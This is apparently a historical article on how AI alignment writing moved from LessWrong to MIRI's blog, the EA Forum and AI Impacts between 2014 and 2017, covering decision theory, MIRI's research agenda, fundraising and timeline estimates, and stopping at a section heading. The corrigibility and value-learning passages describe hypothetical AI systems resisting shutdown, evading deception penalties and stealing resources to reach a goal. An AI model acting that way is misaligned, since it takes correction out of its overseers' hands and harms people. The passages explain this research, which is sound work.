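# Specialized Venues for AI Alignment Writing Outside LessWrong, 2014 to 2017

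## Alignment research and LessWrong before 2015

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue what their developers intend, including systems more capable than people. Before 2014, most public discussion of it took place on LessWrong, a group blog whose readers also argued about probability, psychology and procrastination. Over the next three years, much of the writing moved to more specialized sites: a mathematical research forum, a wiki, a research institute's blog, a forum about doing good, a forecasting project and one researcher's personal blogs. The move may have made the technical work more rigorous, but it may also have left it with fewer readers and newcomers. Judging either effect requires some knowledge of LessWrong and of the work that moved away from it.

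### How LessWrong worked

In November 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, began writing about rationality on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. In early 2009 he used those posts to seed LessWrong, a community site of his own. The LessWrong Wiki's *FAQ* dates the start to February, while the article on LessWrong at the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, dates it to early March. Readers called these posts "the sequences", and they served as the site's shared background reading.

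LessWrong ran on code from Reddit, so readers could vote any post or comment up or down. Posts went either to Discussion, which was for links, questions and half-formed ideas, or to Main, which was for longer and more careful pieces of about two thousand words. A user's karma was the sum of the scores on their comments and Discussion posts, plus ten times the scores on their Main posts, so a Main post that ended at minus 5 lost its author 50 points. Anyone could register, but posting in Discussion required a few points of karma and posting in Main required 20. Editors promoted some Main posts to the front page.

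So the formal barrier was low. The informal one was higher. Nobody had to read the sequences first, but a newcomer who repeated a mistake that Yudkowsky had already written about could expect downvotes and a link to the relevant post. The LessWrong Wiki asks for "lots of homework" before anyone claims that their god exists, that there is a universally compelling morality, or that they have an easy way to make superintelligent AI safe. It also points beginners to a welcome thread and a weekly open thread, where they could ask questions without doing the homework. (The FAQ is undated, but it links a 2014 reader survey, so it describes the site at about the time people were leaving.)

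LessWrong was a site about clear thinking, and AI was a topic there partly because of recruitment. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that as early as 2003 Yudkowsky planned a book on rationality to attract talent to his AI institute. LessWrong did attract some talent. The institute's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* describes fifteen LessWrong users spending a summer in a house in Santa Clara, and offers later fellows work on decision theory and other "non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI".

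The two subjects also share decision theory, the study of what makes a choice a good one. A person who wants to be rational needs an account of good decisions, and so does a programmer who wants to build such an account into a machine. In March 2009, within weeks of LessWrong's opening, Vladimir Nesov posted a puzzle there called counterfactual mugging. A perfectly reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails. Paying now would only lose you $100, but before the toss, a person with a policy of paying has an expected gain of $4,950, which is half of $10,000 minus half of $100.

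Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, an August 2009 LessWrong post, set out a procedure that handles such cases. The agent never updates on where it finds itself. For each output it could give, it estimates how the world's programs would run if it gave that output, and it picks the output with the highest expected utility. This was the first version of what is now called "updateless decision theory". In a February 2010 LessWrong post, Dai revised it so that the agent chooses a whole policy (what to do on each possible observation) rather than a single action. He had described the 2009 formula's treatment of uncertainty about mathematics as a temporary placeholder, and five years later such uncertainty was a research topic of its own. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* describes LessWrong as the center of discussion about this family of theories in these years.

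### MIRI and the people around it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Berkeley nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It was called the Singularity Institute until 2013, and its first stated mission was to build a "Friendly" self-improving AI. According to Timelines Wiki, from 2013 it cut back its public outreach and focused almost entirely on mathematical research. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the research agenda that resulted from this shift, became executive director in 2015.

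Paul Christiano worked on some of the same problems as MIRI's researchers, who cited his 2014 work on assigning probabilities to logical sentences. He later worked at OpenAI and left to start the Alignment Research Center, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. Effective altruism, whose forum opened in 2014, is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Some of them came to think the answer was reducing risks from AI, which gave MIRI a second audience that included donors.

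### What MIRI wanted to solve

MIRI's blog post *Our new technical research agenda overview* (23 December 2014) announced *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), which laid out this work. Soares and Fallenstein ask how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, how to specify good goals, and how to make sure the agent helps its programmers fix the mistakes they will inevitably make. They justify starting with theory by analogy with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe made an intelligent argument that no mere mechanism could play the game, since no move follows from the last by necessity. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a perfect player that searches the tree of all possible moves. No computer can build the full tree, but without the idea of it nobody could explain why a practical chess program should work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted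 the equivalent of Shannon's tree for intelligent agents in general.

They concede that practice has often come before theory in the history of technology, but they claim that theory has to come first where mistakes can kill people. A reader can accept this and still doubt that the theory of an idealized agent would tell engineers much about the systems they end up building. Much of the later argument about MIRI's work concerns this doubt.

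**Decision theory.** Soares and Fallenstein consider a program playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A player using standard causal reasoning treats the other's move as fixed and finds that defecting is better by 1 either way, so both copies defect and get 1 each. But the copies must make the same move, so if this program cooperates, both get 2. It is hard to turn this into a general rule, which would have to cover a copy written in another programming language, or one that makes the same move only 98% of the time. A harder underlying problem is explaining what it means to ask what would happen if a deterministic program did something that it will not in fact do.

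Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from facts a reasoner already knows. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a box containing an elaborate ball-and-chute machine, whose design the reasoner knows completely without knowing where the ball will come out. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this uncertainty because it assumes a reasoner who already knows every consequence of what they know. One approach spreads probability over every consistent way of assigning true and false to all sentences, and discards an assignment once a contradiction turns up. The choice of starting probabilities remains open. Hutter and colleagues had defined an attractive set in 2013, but Sawin and Demski proved the same year that no computer could even approximate it.

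**Reasoning about successors.** An amateur who hires a grandmaster to play for him can't check the moves by predicting them, because if he could, he wouldn't need the grandmaster. A parent AI that designs a smarter successor is in the same position. Soares and Fallenstein say that program verification can show that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but that vetting an artificial general who runs a whole war is a different problem. The parent has to trust the successor's reasoning in the abstract. Suppose the parent accepts a successor only if it can prove that the successor's actions will be safe, and the successor acts only on its own proofs of safety. The parent must then step from "my successor has proved this safe" to "this is safe". If both use the same formal system, that step amounts to the system proving its own soundness, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem,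 no consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can prove even its own consistency.

**Corrigibility** is an AI system's readiness to let its developers correct it or shut it down. In MIRI's version of the problem, an agent should stop when someone presses its shutdown button, and should have no incentive to prevent or cause the press. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, proposed adjusting the agent's payoffs so that it does equally well whether or not the button is pressed. Soares and Fallenstein call this a partial solution. An agent that is indifferent to its button also has no particular reason to keep the button working. Soares and Fallenstein have little hope for penalizing deception, since a clever agent could keep resisting while staying just outside its programmers' definition of deception.

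Value learning means having an AI system learn what people want from examples, much as a program learns to recognize cats. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a system with the goal of curing cancer that steals resources and kidnaps test subjects. Requests leave many such constraints unsaid, and writing them all out is hopeless, so the system has to learn them. A smarter system might well understand what its makers meant, but that wouldn't be enough to make it act accordingly. People use contraceptives even though they understand what natural selection "intended" sex for.

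There was also a sixth topic, realistic world models, about agents that are themselves part of the world they are trying to predict.

In the revised version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), which gave the "agent foundations" programme its name, Soares and Fallenstein say they looked for problems that were tractable, specific to alignment, unsafe to hand over to an AI, and "uncrowded", meaning that few others were working on them. Choosing uncrowded problems is a sensible way to spend a small budget. It also means that few people anywhere could judge whether the answers were good, which matters for the question of venues. MIRI's page for the paper lists six supporting papers, one for each topic, and four people wrote all of them.

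### The closed email group

Some of the decision theory work happened in private. Many of the first users of the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum (IAFF), the research forum that MIRI launched in November 2014, had belonged to a closed email group on the subject called "decision-theory-workshop", and others had written about it on LessWrong. The dates in Timelines Wiki show roughly how long ideas stayed within the group.

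In April 2010 Gary Drescher, author of the philosophy book *Good and Real*, sent the list a problem now called "agent simulates predictor". It is a variant of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a second, smaller prize on the table. In Drescher's version, the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. It can simulate the predictor, learn what is in the box, and conclude that it may as well take both prizes. The predictor can work out that such an agent reasons this way, even without simulating it, so it leaves the box empty. A weaker agent that couldn't run the simulation might have won the million. Extra computing power can therefore leave an agent worse off, which is an awkward result for any theory of ideal reasoning.

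The public saw the problem thirteen months later, when Vladimir Slepnev posted it on LessWrong. Dai's sketch of a further version of his theory took longer. He sent it to the list in 2011, Slepnev described the idea in a blog post in September 2013, and Dai explained it in a LessWrong comment in January 2014. Two cases are too few to establish a typical delay, and both involve ideas that eventually became public. Outsiders can't see the ideas that never left the list, which is part of the problem with a private list.

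Even someone keen enough to start a research group could miss the existing decision theory mailing list. In the LessWrong thread *Announcing a google group for technical discussion of FAI* ("FAI" is friendly AI, an older name for roughly the same goal as alignment), a user invited anyone interested to join a new mailing list for mathematical work. A commenter replied that a decision theory list already existed, though it was dormant. The organizer had never heard of it. The organizer wanted a venue outside LessWrong because the site had had little technical discussion lately, what there was could get lost among everything else, and some possible contributors didn't read the site.

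### LessWrong thins out

By then the site was losing its main writers. Around 2013 Yudkowsky turned mostly to writing fan fiction, and Scott Alexander, its other best-known author, started his own blog, Slate Star Codex. According to the EA Forum article, posts became fewer and worse as a result, and by 2015 activity was a fraction of its peak (it recovered after a relaunch in late 2017). This account relies on a later comment by Alexander, who was well informed but not neutral, since he was one of the people who left. For decision theory in particular, Timelines Wiki labels 2012 "stagnation?". The decline complicates any before-and-after comparison, because a new forum that looked lively next to LessWrong in 2015 was being compared with a site that had already lost much of its activity.

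### Rigor, reach and newcomer access

Three measures help in judging what the narrower sites did, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Rigor is how precisely a piece of work states its claims and how well those claims survive checking by experts. Good evidence of rigor would be a theorem that others have verified, an error that a reader caught and the author fixed, or a favorable verdict from a competent reviewer with no stake in the result. Sawin and Demski's proof is a clear example because it settled a question about another team's proposal. Mathematical notation alone is weak evidence. Rigor is also separate from importance, since a flawless theorem can be irrelevant to AI safety and a loose essay can identify what matters most.

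Reach is how many people read, link to or build on a piece of writing. Where nobody published visitor counts, comments, links and citations have to stand in for them. Posts on Drescher's problem allow a small comparison. LessWrong's index page *Agent Simulates Predictor* shows 76 comments on Slepnev's 2011 post and 4 on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a later IAFF post. The later post followed up on a narrower point, so some of that gap would have appeared on any site. It also credits Slepnev with a formal model of the problem, so the idea had become more exact by then, at least partly through his work rather than the new forum's.

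Newcomer access is how easily someone without prior contacts can learn the subject, post, and get a reply. The evidence for it is a venue's posting rules, its introductory material, the share of contributions that come from people outside the founding circle, and whether anyone answers them. A large readership doesn't guarantee access, because a site can have thousands of readers who can't publish on it.

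A private list provides quick, expert criticism because everyone on it knows the background, but almost no one else can read it or join. A members' forum can let anyone read while only a few people write, which keeps the discussion technical but means new writers are admitted only if someone notices them. An institute's blog can reach donors and journalists who would never open a forum, but the staff choose the topics and outsiders can at best respond. An open forum such as LessWrong gives a stranger the best chance of being heard. It works less well for mathematics because anyone can vote, and most voters can't check a proof.

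## The MIRI blog and the Effective Altruism Forum, 2014 to 2017

Many donors to alignment research could not check a proof. MIRI could reach them through its own blog, where its staff chose the subjects and wrote nearly everything. It could also reach them on the EA Forum, where anyone with an account could ask the staff awkward questions and other donors could read the answers.

### What MIRI published on its blog

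In the spring of 2015, a single page of the blog included most of its usual kinds of post. In the top post, *2014 in review*, Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director before Soares, explained that most of the year's research effort had gone into attracting people to the field and helping them learn the material. MIRI had four full-time technical researchers by then, up from one, and about 85 people had attended its "MIRIx" workshops.

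One of Muehlhauser's interviews with outside experts appeared further down. It was with Bill Hibbard, an emeritus scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who had recently self-published a book that analyzes the behavior of future AI agents mathematically. Michael Littman had compared designing safety mechanisms for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with abilities as broad as a person's) to engineering airbags before anyone has thought of cars. Muehlhauser asked Hibbard how he would defend his work to a skeptic who agreed with Littman.

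Another post answered Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who had reviewed Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Davis took Bostrom to be claiming that a superintelligent machine would be virtually omnipotent. MIRI replied that an AI could have the kind of advantage over people that people have over chimpanzees without being all-powerful. The blog presented critics' views, but MIRI chose which critics to include.

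MIRI also published a monthly newsletter with links to alignment writing. The *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) links to new technical write-ups, two pieces from AI Impacts and a magazine article about MIRI's decision theory. By then the writing was spread over so many sites that the newsletter helped subscribers keep up without visiting them all.

Notices of technical results were short and linked to the mathematics instead of including it. When Patrick LaVictoire, a MIRI researcher, wrote an introduction to Löb's theorem, the blog reproduced his opening paragraphs, which explain why so many MIRI papers cite a result in logic from 1955. The theorem illustrates the self-reference that arises when a program treats its own output as part of the world it reasons about. Below the excerpt were a link for discussing the report and an invitation to join a mailing list for new results. The blog announced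 the public launch of IAFF, MIRI's research forum, in the same way.

In its review of 2015, MIRI (2016) counts twenty new strategic and explanatory pieces, of which eleven were strategic analyses and only two were interviews. New forecasting research went to AI Impacts instead. MIRI still expected its remaining outreach to bring in donors and, eventually, researchers.

### Fundraising under Soares

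Soares took over as executive director at the start of June 2015. He copied his first blog post as director to LessWrong as *Taking the reins at MIRI*, and told readers there that he hoped to keep their support as MIRI moved towards the mainstream.

That summer Soares (2015) announced a fundraiser on the EA Forum with five targets, each attached to a plan:

| Target | What MIRI would do with it |
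|---|---|
| $250,000 | Carry on as before and add one to three researchers |
| $500,000 | Grow to ten core researchers and perhaps hire specialists in type theory |
| $1.5 million | Recruit mathematicians from beyond the circle already interested in its work |
| $3 million | Strengthen basic operations and host specialized conferences |
| $6 million | Start a second research team with a different approach |

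MIRI had dropped its usual matching scheme, so large donors gave without matching other people's donations. By the end of the fundraiser, 263 donors had contributed $631,957, an average of about $2,400. The total passed MIRI's second target but fell well short of the third. A commenter on the forum liked the targets because they made it easier to think about what a donation would change.

Soares claimed that money given in 2015 would go much further than money given several years later. Interest in AI safety had jumped that year, but it might fade or all go into near-term problems such as the safety of drones and driverless cars. MIRI had a research agenda ready and could influence what the newcomers worked on. The argument is reasonable, but almost any fundraiser has a motive to make it. Soares asked readers to email their questions and promised answers on the blog every Monday and Friday.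 Soares used one of those posts to answer questions from effective altruists, including Maxwell Fritz, who accepted that AI was a real concern but had reservations about MIRI's pitch.

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm essay

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, a long essay published on the blog in October 2017, discusses why people put off preparing for AGI. It starts with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which groups of three students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who feigned indifference reacted only 10% of the time. The likely explanation is that each person tries to look calm while checking whether the others are worried,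 so everyone sees only calm faces.

A fire alarm solves this problem even though it is poor evidence of a fire, weaker than smoke under a door. Yudkowsky can't remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a fire. But everyone hears an alarm and knows that the others have heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. Yudkowsky concludes that people who hesitate over smoke are mostly afraid of embarrassment, and mistake that fear for doubt about whether there is a fire.

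Yudkowsky then responds to people who say that AGI is too distant for anyone to do useful safety work yet. He thinks they are in effect waiting for an event that will make it clear to everybody that it's time to start, and that no such event will come. He also cites Stuart Russell, a professor of AI at Berkeley, who argues that if astronomers spotted a spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. Yudkowsky adds that people who had really decided to start later would have a schedule of what to do and when, and that those without one are just procrastinating. He suggests that researchers who can't think of anything useful to do should spend two hours by the clock trying.

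He next argues from history that "key technological developments still seem decades away, five years before they show up", even to the scientists closest to them. If he is right, AGI could feel decades away until shortly before it arrived, so feeling that it is distant would be no reason to wait.

The experiment supports the claim about how people behave in groups, but it can't show that AGI is dangerous or coming soon. The historical argument has a selection problem, because a list of inventions that surprised the experts leaves out the ones that experts expected and never got. In MetaFilter's discussion of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), a user called zabuni pointed out that AI seemed to have the opposite history, since people had been calling it ten years away for longer than zabuni had been alive. That is a good objection to anyone who is sure AGI is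 near. It weakens Yudkowsky's advice less, because if experts misjudge the timing in both directions, their sense that there is plenty of time is still a bad reason to wait.

MetaFilter users had found the essay on their own. MIRI pointed its readers to discussions on "LessWrong 2.0", as people called the relaunched site, and on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. It had been sending discussion elsewhere for years. It gave readers of LaVictoire's report a link, directed fundraiser questions to an email address, and in October 2016 used the blog to send people with questions to the EA Forum (MIRI, 2016). People therefore read MIRI's work on the blog and debated it on sites where they had accounts and could vote.

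On LessWrong, a commenter whom others addressed as Sarah, who expected AI later than Yudkowsky did, replied. She agreed that productive safety work was already possible, and thought that MIRI and OpenAI were probably doing some of it. She objected to the idea that people *ought to feel* urgency about AI, because she doubted that anyone ever ought to feel a certain way. Yudkowsky had also written that the date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, which outsiders may not see. Sarah called this technically true but not probabilistic enough, arguing that the lack of any sign of a secret strong AI in the published literature is at least weak evidence that there isn't one. She also suspected that intelligence needs something more like concepts than the pattern recognition of 2017's neural networks, and she was confident that ideas already published wouldn't produce strong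 AI within five to ten years.

Another user objected that none of this contradicted the argument about alarms, and Sarah more or less agreed. The two sides differed about when AGI would come, and the essay had argued that people should start work without settling that question.

Yudkowsky's essay cited a survey in which AI researchers predicted automation in 44 or 121 years, depending on whether the question was about tasks or occupations. A reader in the LessWrong thread suggested that the order of the questions might explain part of the gap. Researchers asked about all occupations had first estimated dates for a series of increasingly difficult jobs, and may have pushed each answer later to stay consistent. Someone familiar with the survey confirmed that the questions came in that order.

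Readers were harsher to a user who asked what evidence there was that AI would overtake people suddenly, and voted the comment below zero. Another user replied with a reading list. A third objected to the downvotes and said the relaunched site's front page offered no easy way to find that evidence.

A commenter linked Yudkowsky's essay in a later EA Forum thread, *New article from Oren Etzioni*. The thread discusses the AI researcher's view that certain advances will act like canaries in a coal mine and leave ample time to respond. The commenter questioned whether the time would be ample.

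### The EA Forum's first rules

The EA Forum opened in 2014 with posts carried over from a group blog that early members of the effective altruism movement had written since 2012. Its software was almost identical to LessWrong's, with the same voting and threaded comments. One early user worried that the resemblance would lead people to treat the forum as another LessWrong, although the movement had its own culture.

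Ryan Carey, who helped run the forum, said the organizers would curate the posts for the first month and keep them fairly general, so that as many people as possible would feel the site was for them. After that they would open it up. His rule of thumb was that a piece should be at least three of "fun to read", "substantial", "relevant" and "reasoned". A piece with two of these qualities should go in an open thread or on Facebook, and a piece with only one shouldn't be posted anywhere.

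Several users wanted somewhere less formal. One had questions that he thought too slight for a full post but wouldn't raise on Facebook, where hundreds or thousands of people might read them. Another pointed out that every comment would stay on the internet under its author's name forever. They asked for subforums or a second tier of minor posts. Carey was reluctant. He said that LessWrong's division into Main and Discussion had been one of its most unpopular features, and that effective altruists were already scattered over Facebook groups, personal blogs, Twitter, Tumblr and a subreddit. He was reluctant to divide the forum while alignment writing was splitting up. Without a less formal section, hesitant beginners had only the open threads, but they could learn from the curated month that they could take part without knowing any mathematics.

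### MIRI answers its donors

On 11 June 2015, less than two weeks into his new job, Soares spent three hours answering questions on the forum. He gave more than thirty answers in the thread, *I am Nate Soares, AMA!* ("ask me anything") (Soares, 2015). When someone asked how MIRI measured its success, he listed countable things such as papers, forum posts, workshop attendees and people outside MIRI who had produced a technical result. He also listed progress on the core problems, but called that "a very fuzzy metric".

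He said MIRI was then short of researchers rather than money, though he expected that to reverse by the end of the year if hiring went well. The year before, MIRI had steered some donors to the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which had a bigger funding gap. He also said that ten people giving as much as MIRI's most generous wage-earning donors would match the Thiel Foundation's annual donation. This soon mattered because Peter Thiel stopped funding MIRI in 2015.

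Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, asked how Soares could tell that MIRI's research was doing good on balance, since it might prove irrelevant or help somebody else build a dangerous AI. Soares conceded that a good theory of logical uncertainty would quite likely bring AGI closer. He said he would still rather have ten years and systems with well-understood foundations than twenty years of "19 years of hacks and 1 year of patches". He thought the default path led almost entirely to disaster, so the research would mainly bring forward losses that were coming anyway, and would create some chance of a win. His argument depends on that view of the default path, because someone who thinks the world has decent odds without MIRI's theory will see losing ten years as a serious loss.

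The most useful exchange for a donor concerned an essay in which Peter Hurford, an effective altruist, explained his skepticism about "unproven causes". When someone asked Soares to respond to it, he denied that AI alignment was speculative. He compared it to working on nuclear containment in 1942, when physicists had already achieved a chain reaction and were racing to build a bomb. People were spending billions of dollars a year on making AI more capable, and he saw nothing speculative about trying to make their products safe.

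Hurford had also argued that people are bad at influencing the distant future on purpose, especially without objective measures of progress. Soares answered that this is true of attempts to change society, but that mathematicians have a good record of laying the foundations of new fields, as Church and Turing did for computing and Shannon did for information theory. He added that if any one team is unlikely to succeed, donors should fund several. He also said that mathematics provides quick feedback on progress. Elsewhere in the session, he gave the example of Benja Fallenstein finding a way to blackmail the indifferent agent that Stuart Armstrong had proposed, and said it's hard to get more concrete feedback than a proof that an idea doesn't work.

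Hurford then revised his objection. He regretted writing about "unproven" causes, because his real concern was whether a project has tight feedback loops and proceeds by experiment. He thought MIRI met that description in some ways and not in others. Another commenter suggested that MIRI's mathematics had tight feedback loops but no experiments. A donor who followed the whole thread could see the uncertainty in funding MIRI fairly clearly: researchers could prove that a proposed agent lacked a property its designer wanted, but nobody in 2015 could run an experiment to find out whether that property would matter in a real AI system.

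The second session, *Ask MIRI Anything*, took place on 12 October 2016, during another fundraiser. One participant asked how a layman with college-level mathematics should evaluate MIRI's work (MIRI 2016). Rob Bensinger, MIRI's research communications manager, said he knew of no simple test and listed indirect evidence on both sides. In MIRI's favor, Russell's group at Berkeley was interested in some of the same problems, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considered *Logical Induction*, MIRI's new paper on logical uncertainty, important. Against it, the research advisers of the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, didn't think that logical uncertainty or decision theory was likely to matter for safety. Open Philanthropy's reviewers had also found the preliminary results leading up to *Logical Induction* unimpressive, and no leading decision theorist had publicly endorsed MIRI's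 work on decision theory.

Bensinger's list was unusually candid for something a charity published during a fundraising drive. He also told lay readers that they would have to judge the experts because they couldn't judge the mathematics. Open Philanthropy had just given MIRI $500,000, which a casual donor might have taken as an endorsement. In *All of So8res's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum comments, Soares tells a questioner named Gregory that the funder's account of the grant was "definitely quite critical, and not an endorsement", and that he had hoped for more questions of that sort.

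### Larks compares the charities

By 2016 several organizations were asking for money to work on AI safety, and an EA Forum user called Larks began comparing them. Timelines Wiki dates the first of these yearly comparisons to 2016, and Larks continued them until at least 2021. They were modeled on GiveWell's comparisons of global health charities. GiveWell can estimate how many years of life a donation adds, but nobody can measure how much a paper reduces the risk from AI. Larks instead read the year's papers, judged what each one contributed and whether someone else would have written it anyway, and then looked at what each organization had spent. MIRI, which had a budget of about $1.75 million for 2016, did very well on the test of whether others would have written its papers anyway.

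Larks concentrated on published papers and mostly left out blog posts and outreach, so an organization got little credit for results its staff had posted only on a forum. Researchers who wanted donors to notice such work had a reason to turn it into a paper.

Larks valued technical papers highly, partly because they signal quality to donors and to mainstream machine learning researchers. In the review, Larks warmly praises *Logical Induction* but admits to not really having followed the mathematics of *Inductive Coherence*, an earlier MIRI paper on the same problem. Larks was an unusually diligent reader. If even Larks had to take some of the mathematics on trust, most donors must have taken nearly all of it on trust, and a paper full of theorems could impress them whether or not the theorems were any good.

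A LessWrong commenter recommended *2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison* to anyone who wanted an overview of the research, whether or not they planned to donate. The next installment, *2017 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, is also on the Alignment Forum, the research forum that later replaced IAFF. Larks describes MIRI's agent foundations work as so abstract, and so rarely of immediate use, that its quality is hard to judge independently. In an extract on Giving Compass, a philanthropy website, Larks calls MIRI's work a "long-shot bet" on its particular view of the strategic situation, but adds that MIRI is basically irreplaceable for anyone who accepts that view. Larks also admits to having "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science".

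### Plans and proofs

About thirty people started a line of questioning in the 2016 session, and only one asked about the details of a formal result, a paper on getting a theorem-proving program to reason about itself. The others asked whom MIRI would hire next, what it thought of OpenAI, what its biggest mistake of the year had been, or what would persuade its staff to give up. An intelligent outsider can assess the answers to questions like these. If a director says that money is tight, readers can look at the accounts, and if he predicts that he'll hire four researchers, they can count the new hires a year later. Having many readers with different backgrounds also helps, since one may know about charity budgets and another about technology policy.

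This kind of attention is much less useful for a proof, because one qualified reader who finds a gap helps more than a hundred who upvote it. In the same session, MIRI said that it often had outside people check proofs and citations before publication, and that others had commented on drafts of *Logical Induction*. The donors who funded MIRI's most important paper therefore saw little of how it was checked.

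Forum readers could follow prose summaries of results. A MIRI researcher explained there that *Logical Induction* gets around part of the Gödelian obstacle to trusting a successor by having the reasoner believe only that whatever its future self is confident of is *probably* true, rather than that whatever its future self proves is true. A donor could understand from this what MIRI had achieved, but was no better able to judge whether the proof was correct.

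Using the forum got MIRI better questions, but it also limited the audience to people who were already close to the organization. One questioner asked why MIRI hadn't gone to Reddit, where the audience would be much larger. Bensinger replied that effective altruists shared much of MIRI's knowledge and priorities, so its staff could skip the basic background that a Reddit session would have to cover. He thought university groups were better suited to introductory outreach.

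Even these readers couldn't fully understand every disagreement. In October 2016 a questioner asked for the main points of dispute between MIRI and Open Philanthropy, and Soares replied that the two organizations disagreed even about what those points were. Much of the dispute came down to mathematical intuitions that neither side had managed to put into words. In 2017 the forum hosted a detailed assessment of MIRI's research by Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy.

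## AI Impacts and public research on AI timelines, from 2014

MIRI's appeals to donors depended on beliefs about when AGI would arrive and how suddenly. From 2014, a small project called AI Impacts published evidence on both questions on its website. Much of the evidence consists of supercomputer prices, ship tonnages and questionnaires, so donors who had to take *Logical Induction* on trust could check much of it themselves.

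### Pages meant for revision

Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started AI Impacts. According to the organization, it grew out of an experiment in comparing charitable causes through structured arguments and repeated discussion, and the experiment later narrowed to risks from AI. Both founders wrote for the site in its early days, while Christiano also worked on his own proposals for aligning AI systems. Grace went on to lead the project.

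The project ran on very little money. In July 2015, Grace's *New funding for AI Impacts* announced $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute to last until September, and $49,310 from the Future of Life Institute for the year after that. Together the grants paid for one part-time researcher, with a little left over for workshops and the website. The Future of Life Institute's grant page, *AI Impacts*, gives Grace's affiliation as MIRI, so the project had its own subject and website but was not really a separate institution. Larger sums came later. EA Forum's *AI Impacts (Organisation)* lists over $450,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by July 2022, and over $180,000 from Open Philanthropy.

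Grace and Christiano organized the site as pages, each about one issue or one body of evidence. AI Impacts intended to keep revising these pages and to note outstanding disagreements on them. The site also had a blog. In *The AI Impacts Blog*, Christiano and Grace promised to show readers the most interesting findings before they got lost in a "dense network of research pages".

AI Impacts could revise a page in place whenever someone found a better number. Other pages could build on it, so a reader who doubted a conclusion could follow the links to the figure it depended on. A blog post, by contrast, has a date and is read that week, and corrections usually go in a comment or a later post. Referees criticize a journal paper before publication, and it then stays fixed, which makes it slow to publish but easy to cite. The drawbacks of an AI Impacts page were that no referee had to approve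 it and that somebody had to keep revising it, on a budget that covered one person part-time.

### The brain as a network

*Brain performance in TEPS* (2015), an early AI Impacts page, counts messages in the human brain to estimate how powerful a computer would have to be to match it. The roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and Sandberg and Bostrom had each estimated how much computing a brain does, which is hard to measure because nobody knows in detail how the brain represents its computations. Much of the work in large computers is moving data, and the brain also seems to use a lot of its energy on communication, at least a tenth by the project's estimate. Long-distance messages in the brain are mostly spikes traveling between neurons, which are comparatively easy to count.

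TEPS stands for "traversed edges per second". In the standard test, a computer searches a huge random network by visiting a starting point's neighbors, then their neighbors, and so on, and its score is the number of connections it follows each second. A brain can't take the test, but it is a network of neurons joined by synapses. AI Impacts counts each signal across a synapse as one connection followed, which gives a short calculation:

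- A brain has 180 to 320 trillion synapses.
- An average neuron fires between 0.1 and 2 times a second, and the estimate assumes that the average synapse carries signals at the same rate.
- Multiplying the low figures gives 18 trillion TEPS, and multiplying the high ones gives 640 trillion.

The top computer in the November 2014 rankings, Sequoia at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reached about 23 trillion. This was already above the low estimate for the brain, but the high estimate was about 28 times Sequoia's figure. Most of the range in the brain estimates comes from the firing rate, which varies by a factor of 20, while the synapse count varies by a factor of less than 2.

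AI Impacts then estimated that matching a brain would cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour, given that a billion TEPS cost about $0.26 an hour. It compared this with a person who costs $100 an hour. To match that, the price would have to fall by a factor of 47 at the low end and 1,700 at the high end. If TEPS per dollar grows tenfold every four years, this would take 4 × log₁₀(47), or about 7 years, in the first case and 4 × log₁₀(1,700), or about 13 years, in the second. Counting from 2015, that means some time between 2022 and 2028. AI Impacts admitted that the growth rate was a rough guess.

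Some of the assumptions could make the estimate too low. It ignores communication inside neurons. A spike may carry more information than one step in the benchmark, though one author expected this to change the result by less than a factor of two. The benchmark's networks have about 32 connections per point, while a neuron has thousands. AI Impacts therefore presents the result as a lower bound on the communication needed to simulate a brain at the level of neurons and their firing, and a computer that reached it would still need useful software.

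Even so, anyone who disagrees with the estimate can see which number to change, a modest kind of rigor that many forecasts lack. The promised revision is less impressive, because the wiki copy records an update in December 2020 but gives the same price range "at current prices" as the main site, which relies on the 2014 rankings. The main site's summary also puts the wait at seven to fourteen years, while the calculation below it gives seven to thirteen. The slip is harmless, but it suggests that nobody was checking closely. The page has four comments, one of which recommends redoing the comparison with less precise arithmetic, though that concerns calculation speed rather than communication. Another site linked to the estimate under the headline "Human Brain 30 Times Faster than Best Supercomputers", which it credited to the engineering association IEEE. The headline gave only the top of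 the range and omitted the bottom, where the supercomputer is faster.

### Sudden jumps in older technologies

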